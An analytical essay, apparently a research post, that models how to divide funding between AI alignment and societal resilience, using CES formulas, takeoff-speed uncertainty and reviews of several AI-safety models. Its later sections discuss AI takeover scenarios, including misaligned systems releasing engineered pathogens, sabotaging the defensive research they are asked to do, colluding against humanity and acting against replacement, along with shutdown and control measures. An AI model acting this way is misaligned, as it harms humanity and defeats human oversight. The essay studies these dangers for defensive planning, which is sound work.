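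Protecting nothing makes sense in their model because each attack costs the defender only $25,000, on an asset worth $1 million. A planner trying to prevent a permanent catastrophe has far more to lose, and can't wait for the catastrophe to reveal the weak link. Smaller incidents might reveal it, but only if they involve the same weakness that a catastrophe would.

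## How does the elasticity of substitution change the split?

In the additive form, money for one protection can make up for a lack of money for the other at a fixed rate. In the weakest-link form, it can't make up for it at all. Alignment and resilience probably belong somewhere in between. Constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formulas cover the whole range with one adjustable number. The economists Kenneth Arrow, Hollis Chenery, Bagicha Minhas and Robert Solow introduced them to economics in a 1961 paper on capital and labour, as Biddle recounts in *The Origins of the CES Production Function* (2020). Applied to alignment and resilience, the formula is

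*Y* = [*w* · *a*^ρ + (1 − *w*) · *r*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is an index of overall protection, *w* is the weight on alignment, between 0 and 1, and ρ is a number no greater than 1. The elasticity of substitution is

σ = 1/(1 − ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how strongly relative cost affects the best mix of alignment and resilience. If a unit of alignment becomes 1% more expensive relative to a unit of resilience, the cheapest way to reach a given *Y* uses about σ% less alignment per unit of resilience.

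| σ | ρ | *Y* | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 1 | *wa* + (1 − *w*)*r* | Linear |
| 1 | Approaches 0 | *a*^*w* × *r*^(1 − *w*) | Cobb–Douglas |
| 0 | Approaches minus infinity | The smaller of *a* and *r* | Weakest-link |

Economists such as Growiec and Muck call inputs gross complements if σ is below 1 and gross substitutes if it is above 1. By the cross-partial test, however, inputs are complements in *Y* if more of one raises the marginal value of the other. This is true in the CES formula at any σ between zero and infinity, so even "gross substitutes" are complements by that test.

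### The best split at equal cost

One more unit of alignment raises *Y* by *w* · *a*^(ρ−1) · *Y*^(1−ρ), and one more unit of resilience raises it by (1 − *w*) · *r*^(ρ−1) · *Y*^(1−ρ). If the two cost the same, these gains must be equal at the best split. The factor containing *Y* cancels, leaving

(*a*/*r*)^(1−ρ) = *w*/(1 − *w*)

Raising both sides to the power σ gives the rule for dividing the money:

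*a*/*r* = (*w*/(1 − *w*))^σ

With *w* at 0.6 and a budget of ten units, the results are as follows.

| σ | Alignment's share | *Y* at the best split | *Y* at an even split | *Y* with everything on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 5.05 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 60% | 5.10 | 5.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 69% | 5.20 | 5.00 | 3.60 |
| 5 | 88% | 5.45 | 5.00 | 5.28 |
| Infinite | 100% | 6.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |

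A higher σ makes a difference in weights affect the split more. At σ = 1 each input's share equals its weight, but at σ = 5 alignment gets nearly nine tenths of the money if its weight is modestly higher. If the weights are equal, an even split is best at every finite σ, and all splits are equally good in the linear case.

The rule funds both inputs at every finite σ. At σ of 1 or below, *Y* is zero if either input gets nothing. Above 1, *Y* stays positive, but the return per pound on an input rises without limit as its funding approaches zero. A modeller who chooses a CES formula with a finite σ has therefore already decided that the money should be split. The budget doesn't appear in the rule, so a planner with ten units should split them in the same proportions as one with ten thousand. In the additive and weakest-link models, by contrast, alignment's share depended on the budget.

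### When resilience becomes less productive

So far a unit of money has bought a unit of either input. Let *A* and *B* be the productivities of alignment and resilience spending, so that the formula combines *Aa* and *Br* instead of *a* and *r*. The same steps then give

*a*/*r* = (*w*/(1 − *w*))^σ × (*A*/*B*)^(σ−1)

The new factor's exponent, σ − 1, is negative when σ is below 1 and positive when σ is above 1. Suppose *w* is 0.5, so the planner starts with five units each on alignment and resilience. If resilience spending then becomes a quarter as productive, *A*/*B* becomes 4.

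| σ | Resilience's share after the fall | Resilience spending × productivity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 67% | 1.67 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 2 | 20% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.4% | 0.01 |

The fall has two effects. Each pound now buys less resilience, which is a reason to spend on alignment instead. But society also has less resilience than before, so each additional unit is worth more. If alignment is a poor replacement for resilience, the second effect is stronger and the planner should spend more on resilience, much as a household may spend more on heating after fuel prices rise, even though it uses less. If alignment is a good replacement, the first effect is stronger and the planner should spend less on resilience. At σ = 1 the two effects cancel.

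A fall in resilience's effectiveness is therefore not enough to show that resilience should get less money. Two planners can agree on the size of the fall and still move money in opposite directions because one thinks σ is 0.5 and the other thinks it is 2. If both kept the even split, each would lose 10% of the *Y* they could have had. If each adopted the other's allocation, the planner facing σ = 0.5 would lose 58% and the one facing σ = 2 would lose 22%.

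### Money that has already been spent

Taken literally, a CES formula with σ at 1 or below implies that a country with no new resilience spending has no protection at all, however good its alignment research. Yet hospitals, police forces and computer security teams already exist, and in our example society's defences hold half the time before the planner spends anything. The formula has to include this existing protection as starting stocks, *a*₀ and *r*₀, measured in the same units as new spending:

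*Y* = [*w*(*a*₀ + *a*)^ρ + (1 − *w*)(*r*₀ + *r*)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The rule now gives the best ratio of the totals, *a*₀ + *a* to *r*₀ + *r*, and new money goes wherever it brings the totals closest to that ratio. Suppose the existing stocks are worth 10 units of alignment and 5 of resilience, *w* is again 0.6, and ten new units bring the total to 25. At σ = 0 the totals should be equal, so alignment gets only 2.5 of the new units. It gets 5 at σ = 1 and 7.3 at σ = 2. At σ = 5 alignment should have 22.1 of the 25 units, which would take 12.1 new units, so it gets all ten. Starting stocks therefore make corner solutions possible again, although the plain formula excluded them.

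Starting stocks also complicate the reversal at σ = 1, because a fall in productivity may or may not affect the protection that already exists. Suppose each stock starts at 10 units, the weights are equal, and resilience again becomes a quarter as productive.

| Resilience's share of the new money | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No starting stocks | 67% | 50% | 20% |
| Old and new resilience both lose three quarters of their effect | 100% | 50% | 0% |
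| Only new resilience spending loses three quarters of its effect | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At σ = 0.5, the advice switches from spending everything on resilience to spending nothing on it. In the last row, new spending on resilience buys less, but existing defences work as well as before, so resilience has not become scarcer. An AI system that finds flaws in installed software would weaken old and new defences alike, whereas a shortage of trained security staff would mainly reduce what new money can buy. A planner who applies the simple rule to a problem like the staff shortage could move money in the wrong direction even with the right value of σ.

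### What the weight means

The value of *w* can depend on the units used to measure the inputs, so it can be a mistake to treat it as the importance of alignment and ask experts for it directly. *On the Benefits of Normalization in Production Functions* (Embrey, 2019) shows how units affect the weight. A goldsmith uses 100 grams of gold, at $40 a gram, for each month of skilled labour, which costs $4,000, so gold and labour each account for half of the spending. If this mix is optimal and σ is 2, the weight on gold in the formula must be 1/11 when the goldsmith measures gold in grams, but 100/101 when measuring it in tonnes. At σ = 0.5, the two values are 100/101 and 1/10,001. The weight equals gold's share of spending regardless of the units only when σ = 1.

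Measuring alignment and resilience both in pounds avoids the confusion between grams and tonnes, but we still have to choose a reference point. In our formula, *w* = 0.6 means that when spending on the two is equal, an extra pound of alignment adds 1.5 times as much to *Y* as an extra pound of resilience. An expert is more likely to be thinking about present budgets, which may not be equal. Embrey's remedy is to normalise each input by dividing it by its amount at a chosen reference point, such as current spending. The weight is then the input's best share of spending at that point.

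Suppose an expert looks at a field that spends 2 units on alignment and 8 on resilience, and judges that 1% more alignment would raise protection by 0.6%, compared with 0.4% for 1% more resilience. With the formula normalised at that point, alignment's best share is

- 20% at σ = 0
- 38% at σ = 0.5
- 60% at σ = 1
- 90% at σ = 2

In the earlier table, with the same weight of 0.6, the shares were 50%, 55%, 60% and 69%. A low elasticity therefore keeps the two inputs close to their proportions at the reference point, rather than favouring an even split as such. The plain formula sets those proportions at one to one by default. Embrey notes that teachers routinely explain the need to choose proportions in the strict weakest-link case, but researchers tend to forget it once σ is slightly above zero. *The normalized CES production function*, a survey by Klump, McAdam and Willman, describes normalisation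 as a promising solution to many of the difficulties that had held back the use of elasticities other than 1.

### Turning the index into a probability

*Y* can't be a probability of survival, because doubling both inputs doubles it. The modeller needs another function to convert *Y* into a probability. In a single scenario, any such function that increases with *Y* leaves the best split unchanged.

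Even when σ = 1, the conversion from money to protection can affect the split if the planner averages over several scenarios. For example, suppose two scenarios are equally likely, with σ = 1 in both and no starting stocks. In the first, alignment has a weight of 0.8. In the second, resilience has a weight of 0.8 and the same money provides half as much protection. A planner who knew which scenario was real would give alignment 8 of the ten units in the first and 2 in the second, whatever the conversion.

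If the planner doesn't know which scenario is true, and the probability of survival is *Y*/10, the best split gives alignment 6.4 units. If the probability is *Y*/(1 + *Y*), alignment gets 4.5. *Y*/10 rises in a straight line, so using it favours the scenario in which money achieves more. *Y*/(1 + *Y*) levels off as *Y* rises, so using it favours the scenario in which protection is low and an increase still makes a large difference. Both calculations use the same scenarios, weights, elasticity and budget, but the first gives most of the money to alignment and the second gives most of it to resilience.

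### Elasticities for the earlier models

The CES formula above combines amounts of spending, while the models in earlier sections combined probabilities of failure. One way to connect them is to replace *a* and *r* in the formula with the probabilities that each protection holds, 1 − *p* and 1 − *q*, with equal weights. At infinite σ, the planner then minimises *p* + *q*, as in the additive model. At σ = 1, the planner maximises (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*), as in the series model with independent failures. At σ = 0, only the weaker protection counts. All three are series models, so this version of the formula cannot represent defences that act as a backup.

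In our example with diminishing-percentage curves, the best amount for alignment is 1.6 units out of ten at infinite σ, 1.2 at σ = 1, 0.9 at σ = 0.5 and zero at σ = 0, so resilience gets at least 84% of the money at every σ. When the formula combined spending directly, with *w* at 0.6, alignment's share ranged from 50% to 100% over the same range of σ. A statement such as "σ is about 0.5" therefore means little unless the speaker also says what the formula combines.

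The parallel model gives a different connection. With diminishing-percentage curves, the risk *pq* in our example is

10/[(10 + *a*)(10 + *r*)]

Minimising this is the same as maximising a Cobb–Douglas formula with equal weights and starting stocks of 10 units each, so σ is 1. With constant-percentage curves, the risk depends only on the total *a* + *r*, so σ is infinite. With straight lines, the model is not in the CES family, because putting everything into either protection is equally good and an even split is worse. In a CES formula, a mixture of two equally good allocations is never worse than either.

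In all three cases, catastrophe requires both protections to fail. Only the response curves differ, yet σ can be 1, infinite or undefined. An expert's answer to how readily resilience can replace alignment depends on both the structure of the risk and the returns to spending, so two experts who agree about the structure could still give different answers.

### Research and influence in Cook and Corlouer's model

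Cook and Corlouer's model, published in October 2022, seems to be the closest precedent for using a CES formula to divide money for AI safety. In it, a single funder decides each year how much to save and how much to spend on "research" and "influence". The funder aims to raise the probability that the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, goes well.

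Research covers technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models, which would be enough if the funder's community fully controlled the system. Influence is how much control the community actually has over AGI development, for example through personal connections or policy. Influence is not resilience, because persuading a developer to use a safety technique doesn't help a hospital withstand an attack. The model's recommended split therefore doesn't apply to alignment and resilience, but its construction shows how to handle stocks and probabilities.

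The technical appendix combines the two stocks into an index of "preparedness":

*S* = [γ*R*^ρ + (1 − γ)*I*^ρ]^(1/ρ)

*R* is the stock of research, *I* is the stock of influence and γ is the weight on research. Cook, who supplied the estimates, set γ at 0.6 and ρ at 0.3, which makes σ about 1.43. He chose this elasticity because he thought the problem was mainly technical but couldn't in practice be solved without influencing AI developers. He also acknowledged that γ can't be derived from first principles because of the choice of units, which is the difficulty Embrey describes.

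The starting stocks come from estimates of past spending, about $198 million on research since 2005 and $167 million on influence since 2015. Each year's spending adds to the stocks with steeply diminishing returns, so doubling the year's research spending produces only 23% more growth in that stock, and doubling influence spending produces 15% more. The stocks also lose value, research by about 3% a year and influence by half in less than three years. Influence becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it, and could eventually cost fifty times as much as in 2015.

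An S-shaped curve then converts preparedness into the probability of success:

1/(1 + e^(−*l*(*S* − *S*₀)))

Here *l* sets how steep the curve is, and *S*₀ is the preparedness at which success is 50% likely. The default settings give a 10% probability of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. The model averages the probability of success over possible AGI arrival dates, so the shape of the curve affects the best plan. A rich funder spends quickly to reach the steep middle of the curve, while a poorer one saves to reach it later.

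Cook and Corlouer ran nine cases, combining three levels of difficulty with median dates for AGI of 2030, 2040 and 2050. In all nine, research and influence each received roughly half of the spending. The best annual rate of spending in the 2020s ranged from about 5% to about 35% of the funder's capital, while they put the actual rate at 3% or less. The best rate was highest for a hard problem with AGI expected by 2030, and was about 12% for a medium problem with AGI expected by 2040.

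The even split depends heavily on the elasticity and other inputs. When research and influence were very poor substitutes, with σ at about 0.09, the funder had to spend fast to acquire influence, because the starting stocks contained much more research after weighting. When they were perfect substitutes, nearly all the money went to research, which was cheaper. Cook and Corlouer warn that different assumptions about diminishing returns could easily change the shares. Cook wrote that he had thought about each of the model's roughly 40 inputs for at least five minutes, but sometimes no longer than that.

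In November 2022, Cook added a simulation that drew nearly all the inputs at random. The best plan with a constant spending rate spent 4% to 6% of capital a year, which supported the claim that funders were spending too slowly. But the simulation fixed the split between research and influence at 50:50, so it provides no evidence that an even split is robust.

Trammell thought the model's mistakes were large enough to make its numerical conclusions unreliable. He gave the example of the "fire alarm", an optional feature in which the funder learns that AGI is close and can spend some of the remaining money in a final push. The value of spending before and after the alarm appeared to depend on the units used to measure money.

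When a model raises a sum of money to a power, the effect of changing the exponent depends on the unit of money. Suppose the funder spends $500 million and the exponent falls from 0.3 to 0.1, which is meant to represent worse returns. If the model measures money in millions, the result falls from 6.5 to 1.9. If it measures money in billions, the result rises from 0.81 to 0.93, as if returns had improved.

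Cook replied that he didn't think this error affected the main results, because they assumed no spending after the alarm and measured money in millions of dollars, with starting capital in the thousands of those units. That answer seems right for the error he discussed, but he said he had not yet gone through the others. Trammell based his comments on what he called a quick skim, and he recommended the model as a starting point for anyone willing to check its details. The rates of 5% to 35% are best treated as what one set of guesses produced in 2022.

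The financial inputs also soon became outdated. The estimate of at least $4 billion for AI safety was based on the wealth of donors in effective altruism, and more than half of that wealth was Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune, which disappeared when FTX collapsed the following month. Cook said he hoped to publish a corrected follow-up with a lower funding figure. He published posts in December 2022 on how much accurate AI timelines matter for the spending schedule and in January 2023 on small donors, but no corrected version of the model seems to have appeared.

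### More recent models

Work from 2025 and 2026 addresses parts of the problem but does not combine alignment and resilience in one CES formula. In Gan's model, safety knowledge scales down the danger at each level of AI capability, which makes it closer to the multiplicative models. Gan finds that money or computing power for safety is worth more early in the takeoff period, because the knowledge protects against all later danger. In one calibration, adding safety research early and cutting services to customers lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These figures depend on a scenario built from judgments about risk, and they concern when to fund safety research and what to give up for it.

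Other models divide resources between safety and speed. In one described by the University of Chicago Harris School, firms race to build AGI, and each devotes a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter. This could matter to a planner because outside money for alignment might replace what developers would have spent or make up for what competition has cut. But speed raises risk rather than lowering it as resilience does, so these models provide no evidence about σ between alignment and resilience.

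*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models an economy that produces two kinds of goods with the help of AI, and examines when adding AI capacity to devices encourages a software agent to divert less. An appendix replaces the model's Cobb–Douglas formula with a CES one to find the elasticity at which this effect changes sign. That elasticity is between goods that a producer combines into a final product, so its value has no bearing on the split between alignment and resilience. The method is still useful, because a Cobb–Douglas model fixes σ at 1 and can't show that a conclusion would reverse at some other value.

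## How does uncertainty about takeoff speed change the split?

So far *q*(*r*) has been a single known curve, so money spent on resilience always does some good against a misaligned system. If takeoff lasts only weeks, it may do none, because that isn't enough time for a hospital to replace its software or a government to train a new emergency service.

Let π be the probability that takeoff is too fast for resilience to help, in which case the defences fail for certain. Otherwise they fail with probability *q*(*r*), as before. In the parallel structure, the risk is then

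*p*(*a*) × [π + (1 − π)*q*(*r*)]

No amount of resilience spending can bring the bracket below π, while alignment spending lowers the whole product. In our example with diminishing-percentage curves, an even split is best at π = 0, but the best split shifts quickly toward alignment as π rises.

| π | Resilience's best share | Risk at the best split | Risk at an even split | Risk with everything on alignment |
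|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.044 | 0.044 | 0.050 |
| 0.1 | 31% | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.055 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.059 | 0.062 | 0.060 |
| 1/3 | 0% | 0.067 | 0.074 | 0.067 |
| 0.5 | 0% | 0.075 | 0.089 | 0.075 |

To find where resilience drops out, suppose all ten units are on alignment and compare the next small sum spent on either option. Alignment removes the remaining risk at a rate of 1/(10 + 10), or 5% per unit. Resilience starts by lowering *q* at 10% per unit, but this affects only the part of the bracket that comes from slower takeoffs. Its rate is therefore

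10% × (1 − π)*q* / [π + (1 − π)*q*]

The two rates are equal when the fraction is one half, so that fast takeoffs account for half of the bracket. With *q* at 0.5, (1 − π) × 0.5 = π, so π = 1/3. Adding a constant to *q* leaves the bracket log-convex, so no other split can do better when π is above 1/3.

The threshold of one third depends on the numbers we chose. With a budget of *T* units and defences that start with failure probability *q*₀, the threshold is *Tq*₀/(10 + *Tq*₀). A planner with 30 units should fund some resilience if π is below 0.6, but a planner with one unit should do so only if π is below about 0.05. The starting value of *q* also matters, although it had no effect on the split when π was zero. If the defences start out failing 80% of the time instead of 50%, the threshold for ten units rises from 0.33 to 0.44, because resilience can then reduce a larger part of the bracket.

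On the other two curves, with constant-percentage or straight-line returns, any π above zero sends the whole budget to alignment rather than shifting it gradually. A floor under *q* differs from the fall in productivity that raised resilience's share when σ was below 1, because no amount of resilience spending can make up for the loss the floor causes.

π should be the probability of a fast takeoff *given that alignment has failed*, which may be well above the ordinary forecast. Suppose a fifth of takeoffs are fast, and alignment fails in 40% of the fast ones and 15% of the others. The overall probability of alignment failure is still 0.2, but fast takeoffs account for 0.08 of it, so π is 0.4. A planner who used 0.2 would put 1.6 units into resilience, when the best amount was zero.

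### Where each kind of money still works

The argument above assumes that alignment money works as well in a fast takeoff as in a slow one. That is doubtful, since a sudden jump in capability was one of the conditions that Dung and Mai thought could defeat several alignment techniques at once. If alignment spending is useless in fast takeoffs as well, the risk in our example becomes

0.2π + (1 − π)*p*(*a*)*q*(*r*)

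The first term is now a constant. The factor 1 − π shrinks the benefit of all spending equally, so the best split is again five units each, whatever the value of π. At π = 1/3, the best split of ten units lowers the risk from 0.133 to 0.096, compared with a fall to 0.067 if alignment money keeps its effect.

Resilience might also be the only one that keeps working. Ultraviolet lamps installed years earlier still kill airborne germs however fast AI improves, while an alignment method designed for weaker systems might stop working. At π = 0.2, the four possibilities give these splits.

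| What still works in a fast takeoff (our example, π = 0.2) | Best split, alignment to resilience |
|---|---|
| Alignment only | 8.4 : 1.6 |
| Both | 5 : 5 |
| Neither | 5 : 5 |
| Resilience only | 2.9 : 7.1 |

A high chance of fast takeoff therefore favors alignment only if alignment money loses less of its effectiveness in a fast takeoff than resilience money does. This can hold even if alignment money loses much of its effectiveness. If a unit of alignment does half as much in a fast takeoff as in a slow one, and resilience still does nothing in a fast one, resilience's share at π = 0.2 rises only from 16% to 20%. If a unit of alignment does a quarter as much, the share rises to 28%.

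The more a measure relies on people reacting in time, the more value it loses in a fast takeoff. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) imagines the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. The Cuban missile crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. Human thought and institutional schedules would not speed up with the technology. On this view, emergency committees and new legislation would lose most of their value, and measures already in place would lose the least. Forethought adds that some preparations, such as improving slow-moving institutions, are feasible only before the acceleration starts.

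A later takeoff gives society more years to install defences beforehand, and the speed of takeoff determines how much society can add once it begins. Society might therefore have stronger defences against a fast takeoff in 2040 than against a slow one in 2028. In the model, a later date lowers the starting value of *q* and may also lower π, because fewer defences are still unfinished when takeoff begins.

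### The exchange over AI 2027

In April 2025 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. In one of its endings, misaligned AI systems gain the trust of companies and governments. In mid-2030 the systems infect almost everyone with engineered pathogens, trigger the pathogens with a chemical spray and hunt down the survivors with drones.

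Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputed that ending in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He expects slower progress than the scenario describes but accepted its technology for the sake of argument. He objected that the leading AI in the scenario gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. If the strongest AI can cover prairies with factories by 2030, he argued, the second-strongest can install sensors, lamps and air filters in buildings.

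His case on biology relies on combining defences. He suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediate warnings to infected people by 3 and modestly stronger immune responses by 1.5. Multiplied together, these give a factor of 18, which he thinks would stop even measles from spreading. The factors are rough guesses. On computer security, he expects defenders to win eventually, because developers with highly capable bug-finding tools could remove flaws before releasing their code. He concedes that if only an attacker had such a tool, they would find many flaws in the meantime. To counter persuasion, he wants people, especially decision-makers, to have AI advisers that are loyal to them and run on their own devices.

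Buterin names three preconditions for the physical defences to work. The leading AI must not control all the local authorities that provide security, must not be able to hack every region's defences at once, and must not control information so thoroughly that nobody wants to resist. Because all three must hold, they form a series structure inside *q*. If each held with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all three would hold only 51% of the time, so the defences would fail at least 49% of the time even if every filter and lamp worked. Spending on ventilation can't lower that minimum failure rate, but spending on secure software might.

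Kokotajlo (2025) replied in a series of comments in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He agreed that careful preparation could foil any particular method of attack, such as bioweapons, and that a rival company with an aligned AI could deploy the countermeasures quickly enough. But he doubted that such a rival would exist, because he expected power to be too concentrated by then. He thought a six-month lead would probably be too large for the defenders to overcome, since the stronger AI might think of a strategy they had missed or sabotage their countermeasures. He would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expected the extra work of building an aligned system to delay a careful company by more than that.

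Tom Davidson, who has modelled takeoff speeds, said it seemed tolerable for a defender to start six months late, because a physical takeover and the construction of physical defences would both take years.

In terms of the model, *q* depends on the attacker's lead as well as on *r*. Kokotajlo in effect puts every case with a lead of six months or more into π, while Davidson leaves most of them in *q*(*r*). Another paper by Gan, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), shows why the same lead can look so different. It again models an 18-month takeoff, with a capability index that rises from 0 to 1. Progress accelerates so sharply that the index covers its upper half in the last three months. On Gan's formula, when the leader reaches 1, a rival three months behind is at 0.49 and one six months behind is at 0.29. That gap is enormous if the contest is over software, but six months is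 a modest delay if the contest is over how many factories and air filters each side has built.

Gan assumed the shape of that curve, so the curve can't settle the argument. But it suggests that planners need separate values of π for cyber and physical defence. Buterin agrees with Kokotajlo that defence is unrealistic where one actor gets very far ahead. But he thinks policy can change the size of the lead, so he favours spreading AI capabilities widely. Kokotajlo thinks it is essential that the most powerful AIs be aligned, and he would rely on international coordination to govern their development.

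Kokotajlo also set a higher standard for success. He wrote that France might make its power grid and networks resistant to superhuman hacking and still lose a war against an AI that commands the robot armies of the United States and China. He granted that a real attack would probably be messier than the scenario's. Buterin's defences could lower *q* substantially if the outcome is extinction within days, but they might only prolong the conflict if it is a permanent loss of human control.

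### Defences built by the system they are meant to stop

Kokotajlo's other objection was that by 2028 misaligned AI systems might be doing most of the work on defensive technology. These systems could fund many impressive projects and neglect the few that would stop them.

Davidson suggested that a company could check for sabotage by asking its AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and having human experts draw up their own list. A very good idea that only the humans found would be evidence of sabotage, and the company could then train the system against it. Kokotajlo thought the evidence would be too ambiguous to act on. He compared it to OpenAI's failure to pioneer strong rules against the concentration of its own power, which hasn't convinced the public that the company has bad intentions. Lukas Finnveden, another researcher in the thread, answered that a company united behind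 the effort would have far more leverage over its AI than a few non-profits have over OpenAI. Kokotajlo agreed, but said he had been imagining a leadership that trusted its AI. Davidson thought a company was unlikely to put in so much effort.

Because *q* is conditional on alignment having failed, a planner should always estimate it for a world in which the AI that helped build the defences is misaligned. The first effect of sabotage is therefore that *q*(*r*) falls more slowly as *r* rises. If sabotage wastes a quarter of resilience spending, resilience's best share in our example falls from 50% to 33%. If it wastes half, the first halving of *q* costs 20 units instead of 10, and the whole budget should go to alignment. These figures leave out fast takeoffs. They also assume that sabotaged work is merely wasted, whereas a hidden flaw that gave the attacker access to a power grid would be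 worse than no spending.

Davidson's check adds a link between *q* and *a*. Some alignment research produces tests for deception, or weaker models that people can trust, and these could protect defensive work even when the leading system turns out to be misaligned. Suppose half of resilience spending survives sabotage if nobody funds alignment, and this share rises in a straight line to all of it at ten units of alignment:

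*q* = 0.5/[1 + (0.5 + *a*/20) × *r*/10]

The best split is then 7.2 units of alignment and 2.8 of resilience. Alignment gets more than half because it lowers both probabilities. Resilience would get nothing if half its money were always lost, but it gets a share here because alignment spending makes resilience more productive. In the earlier example of crude and subtle failures, alignment work raised *q*. The two effects could easily occur together, and nobody has measured either.

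Finnveden's main point was about collusion. If there are several misaligned superintelligent systems and no aligned one, he expects them to be willing and able to cooperate against humanity and divide the gains. Having many AI companies then helps only if at least one near the frontier has an aligned system. Let *u* be the probability that none does, given that the leader's system is misaligned. If resilience is useless without an aligned ally, *u* has the same effect as π, and the floor under the defences becomes

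1 − (1 − π)(1 − *u*)

When π and *u* are both 0.2, the floor is 0.36. In our example, resilience would get 16% of the budget if only one of the two dangers were present, but it gets nothing when both are.

The value of *u* depends on how similar the companies' mistakes are. Suppose three companies each have a misaligned system with probability 0.2. If the leader's system is misaligned, the chance that the other two are also misaligned is 0.04 if the failures are independent and 1 if they overlap fully. Abram Demski, another commenter, argued that even hundreds of companies would be training AI with similar methods and data. Merging the companies would remove the independent systems, which is why Davidson took Buterin's view as a reason to oppose a single centralised project.

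Davidson also asked why misaligned systems would side with each other rather than with people, since one of them could expose the rest for a reward, and humans have courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Finnveden favoured trying such deals but didn't expect them to prevent a takeover reliably. He thought it less than 50% likely that humans would offer a large share of future resources, even if that offer would work. He also expected that once systems became capable enough, people could no longer tell which one was telling the truth. Davidson accepted that humans might fail to make useful deals, but noted that only a few people would need to agree to one. A good chance of a deal would lower *u*, and preparing for one might cost very little compared with physical defences.

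### Resilience that lowers π

The formula so far treats π as fixed, but *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) suggests that some resilience spending would change it. The paper covers what to do once an AI system is operating outside anyone's control. It separates cases where regaining control would be extremely costly from those where it would be impossible. A response plan is useful only where control can be regained, but resilience built beforehand could make that possible in some cases where it otherwise wouldn't be.

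For example, robots could require regular cryptographic authorisation from human-controlled infrastructure, enforced in hardware so that software can't override it. Power stations could keep a physical shutdown that no cyberattack can disable. Defenders wouldn't have to outthink a superintelligent system, because both measures rely on physical and mathematical limits that apply to any attacker.

If resilience spending can lower π, it may be worth funding even when π starts above the earlier threshold. Suppose π starts at 1/3 in our example and falls with resilience spending along the same diminishing-percentage curve as *q*, halving after ten units. The best share for resilience is then 36%, compared with zero when π is fixed.

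Takeoff speed also affects how officials could respond to a loss of control. For accidental losses of control, such as many AI agents reacting to one another faster than people can follow, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers like the rules that halt share trading when prices collapse. Against a system that is deliberately resisting, Gruetzemacher prefers a series of steps, from isolating one data centre to disconnecting networks and finally shutting down power. Officials would have to authorise each step, and the last would threaten the food, water and medical care of billions of people. A fast takeoff might leave them no time to go through these steps.

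Food reserves and backup power can therefore indirectly lower the risk of takeover. Leaders are more likely to order a shutdown in time if they know the population would survive it. A credible threat of shutdown might also deter a system from trying to take over. Buterin likewise expects that an AI already in a powerful position would be less willing to attack if the attack were likely to fail even in part. But Gruetzemacher notes that a system expecting its developers to replace it soon may take large risks anyway.

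The paper offers a framework and doesn't test any of these measures. Its examples assume that systems secure today would remain secure against a superintelligent attacker. It also leaves out detection, without which nobody would know when to respond. It calls resilience more politically tractable than slowing AI down, but says it is unclear which organisation could do the security work. The 36% in our example depends on lowering π being as easy as lowering *q*, and the paper gives no evidence on the cost of either.

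### Time for alignment research

Resilience could also give alignment researchers more time. Buterin points out that many of the hardware security tools needed for defence would help verify an international treaty limiting advanced chips. If such a treaty slowed AI development, *r* would lower *p* as well as *q*.

Suppose each unit of resilience causes enough delay to lower *p* as much as a fifth of a unit of alignment would. Resilience's best share in our example then rises from 50% to 75% if π is zero, and from zero to 12% if π is 1/3. The 12% figure assumes that the delay helps in fast takeoffs too.

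How much a delay is worth depends on what researchers achieve in it, which Gan treats as the central unknown. In the calibrated scenario, a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The 40% is a judgment by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and Gan chose the productivity of safety research to reproduce it, so the drop is an assumption rather than a finding about pauses. If research were half as productive and the risk without a pause were still 75%, Gan's formula would put the risk with a pause at about 57%. If the research achieved nothing, the pause would raise the risk to almost 76%, because the existing system would stay in use for another year.

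Gan also limits the leader's delay to about a year, the time the AI Futures Project estimates a rival country would need to catch up if the leader stopped. The scenario caps the monthly hazard at about 0.049. Gan finds that no policy can stay within both limits if safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed.

In a slow takeoff, companies might also do more alignment work without outside funding, because they would have more time to notice problems with their products and hear complaints from customers and regulators. Gan's scenario includes a version of this by assuming that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, because a laboratory learns from studying the models it has already deployed. How much companies would do is unknown, and competition could lead them to do less.

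Outside funders should not necessarily move to resilience then. Suppose companies add ten units of alignment work in slow takeoffs and none in fast ones, and resilience is again useless in fast takeoffs.

| Resilience's best share (our example) | No extra industry work | Ten extra units in slow takeoffs |
|---|---|---|
| π = 0 | 50% | 100% |
| π = 0.1 | 31% | 41% |
| π = 0.2 | 16% | 17% |
| Value of π at which the share reaches zero | 0.33 | 0.31 |

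Industry's work makes the funder's alignment money less valuable in slow takeoffs, which favours resilience. But industry's work also makes slow takeoffs safer, so more of the remaining risk comes from fast ones, where only alignment money helps. The first effect is much stronger than the second when fast takeoffs are unlikely, but the two nearly cancel at π = 0.2.

### Evidence on the speed of takeoff

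Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are separate from forecasts of how fast it will then improve. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) gives separate predictions for the full automation of coding and for superintelligence. Its December 2025 version predicts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's previous model did. A later date gives society longer to prepare, but doesn't by itself imply a longer or shorter interval between the two milestones. Gan takes the 18-month figure from the group's judgment on a similar interval, and also tries a 36-month takeoff. A defence that takes three years to install, and is started only when takeoff begins, would be finished just as the 36-month takeoff ended.

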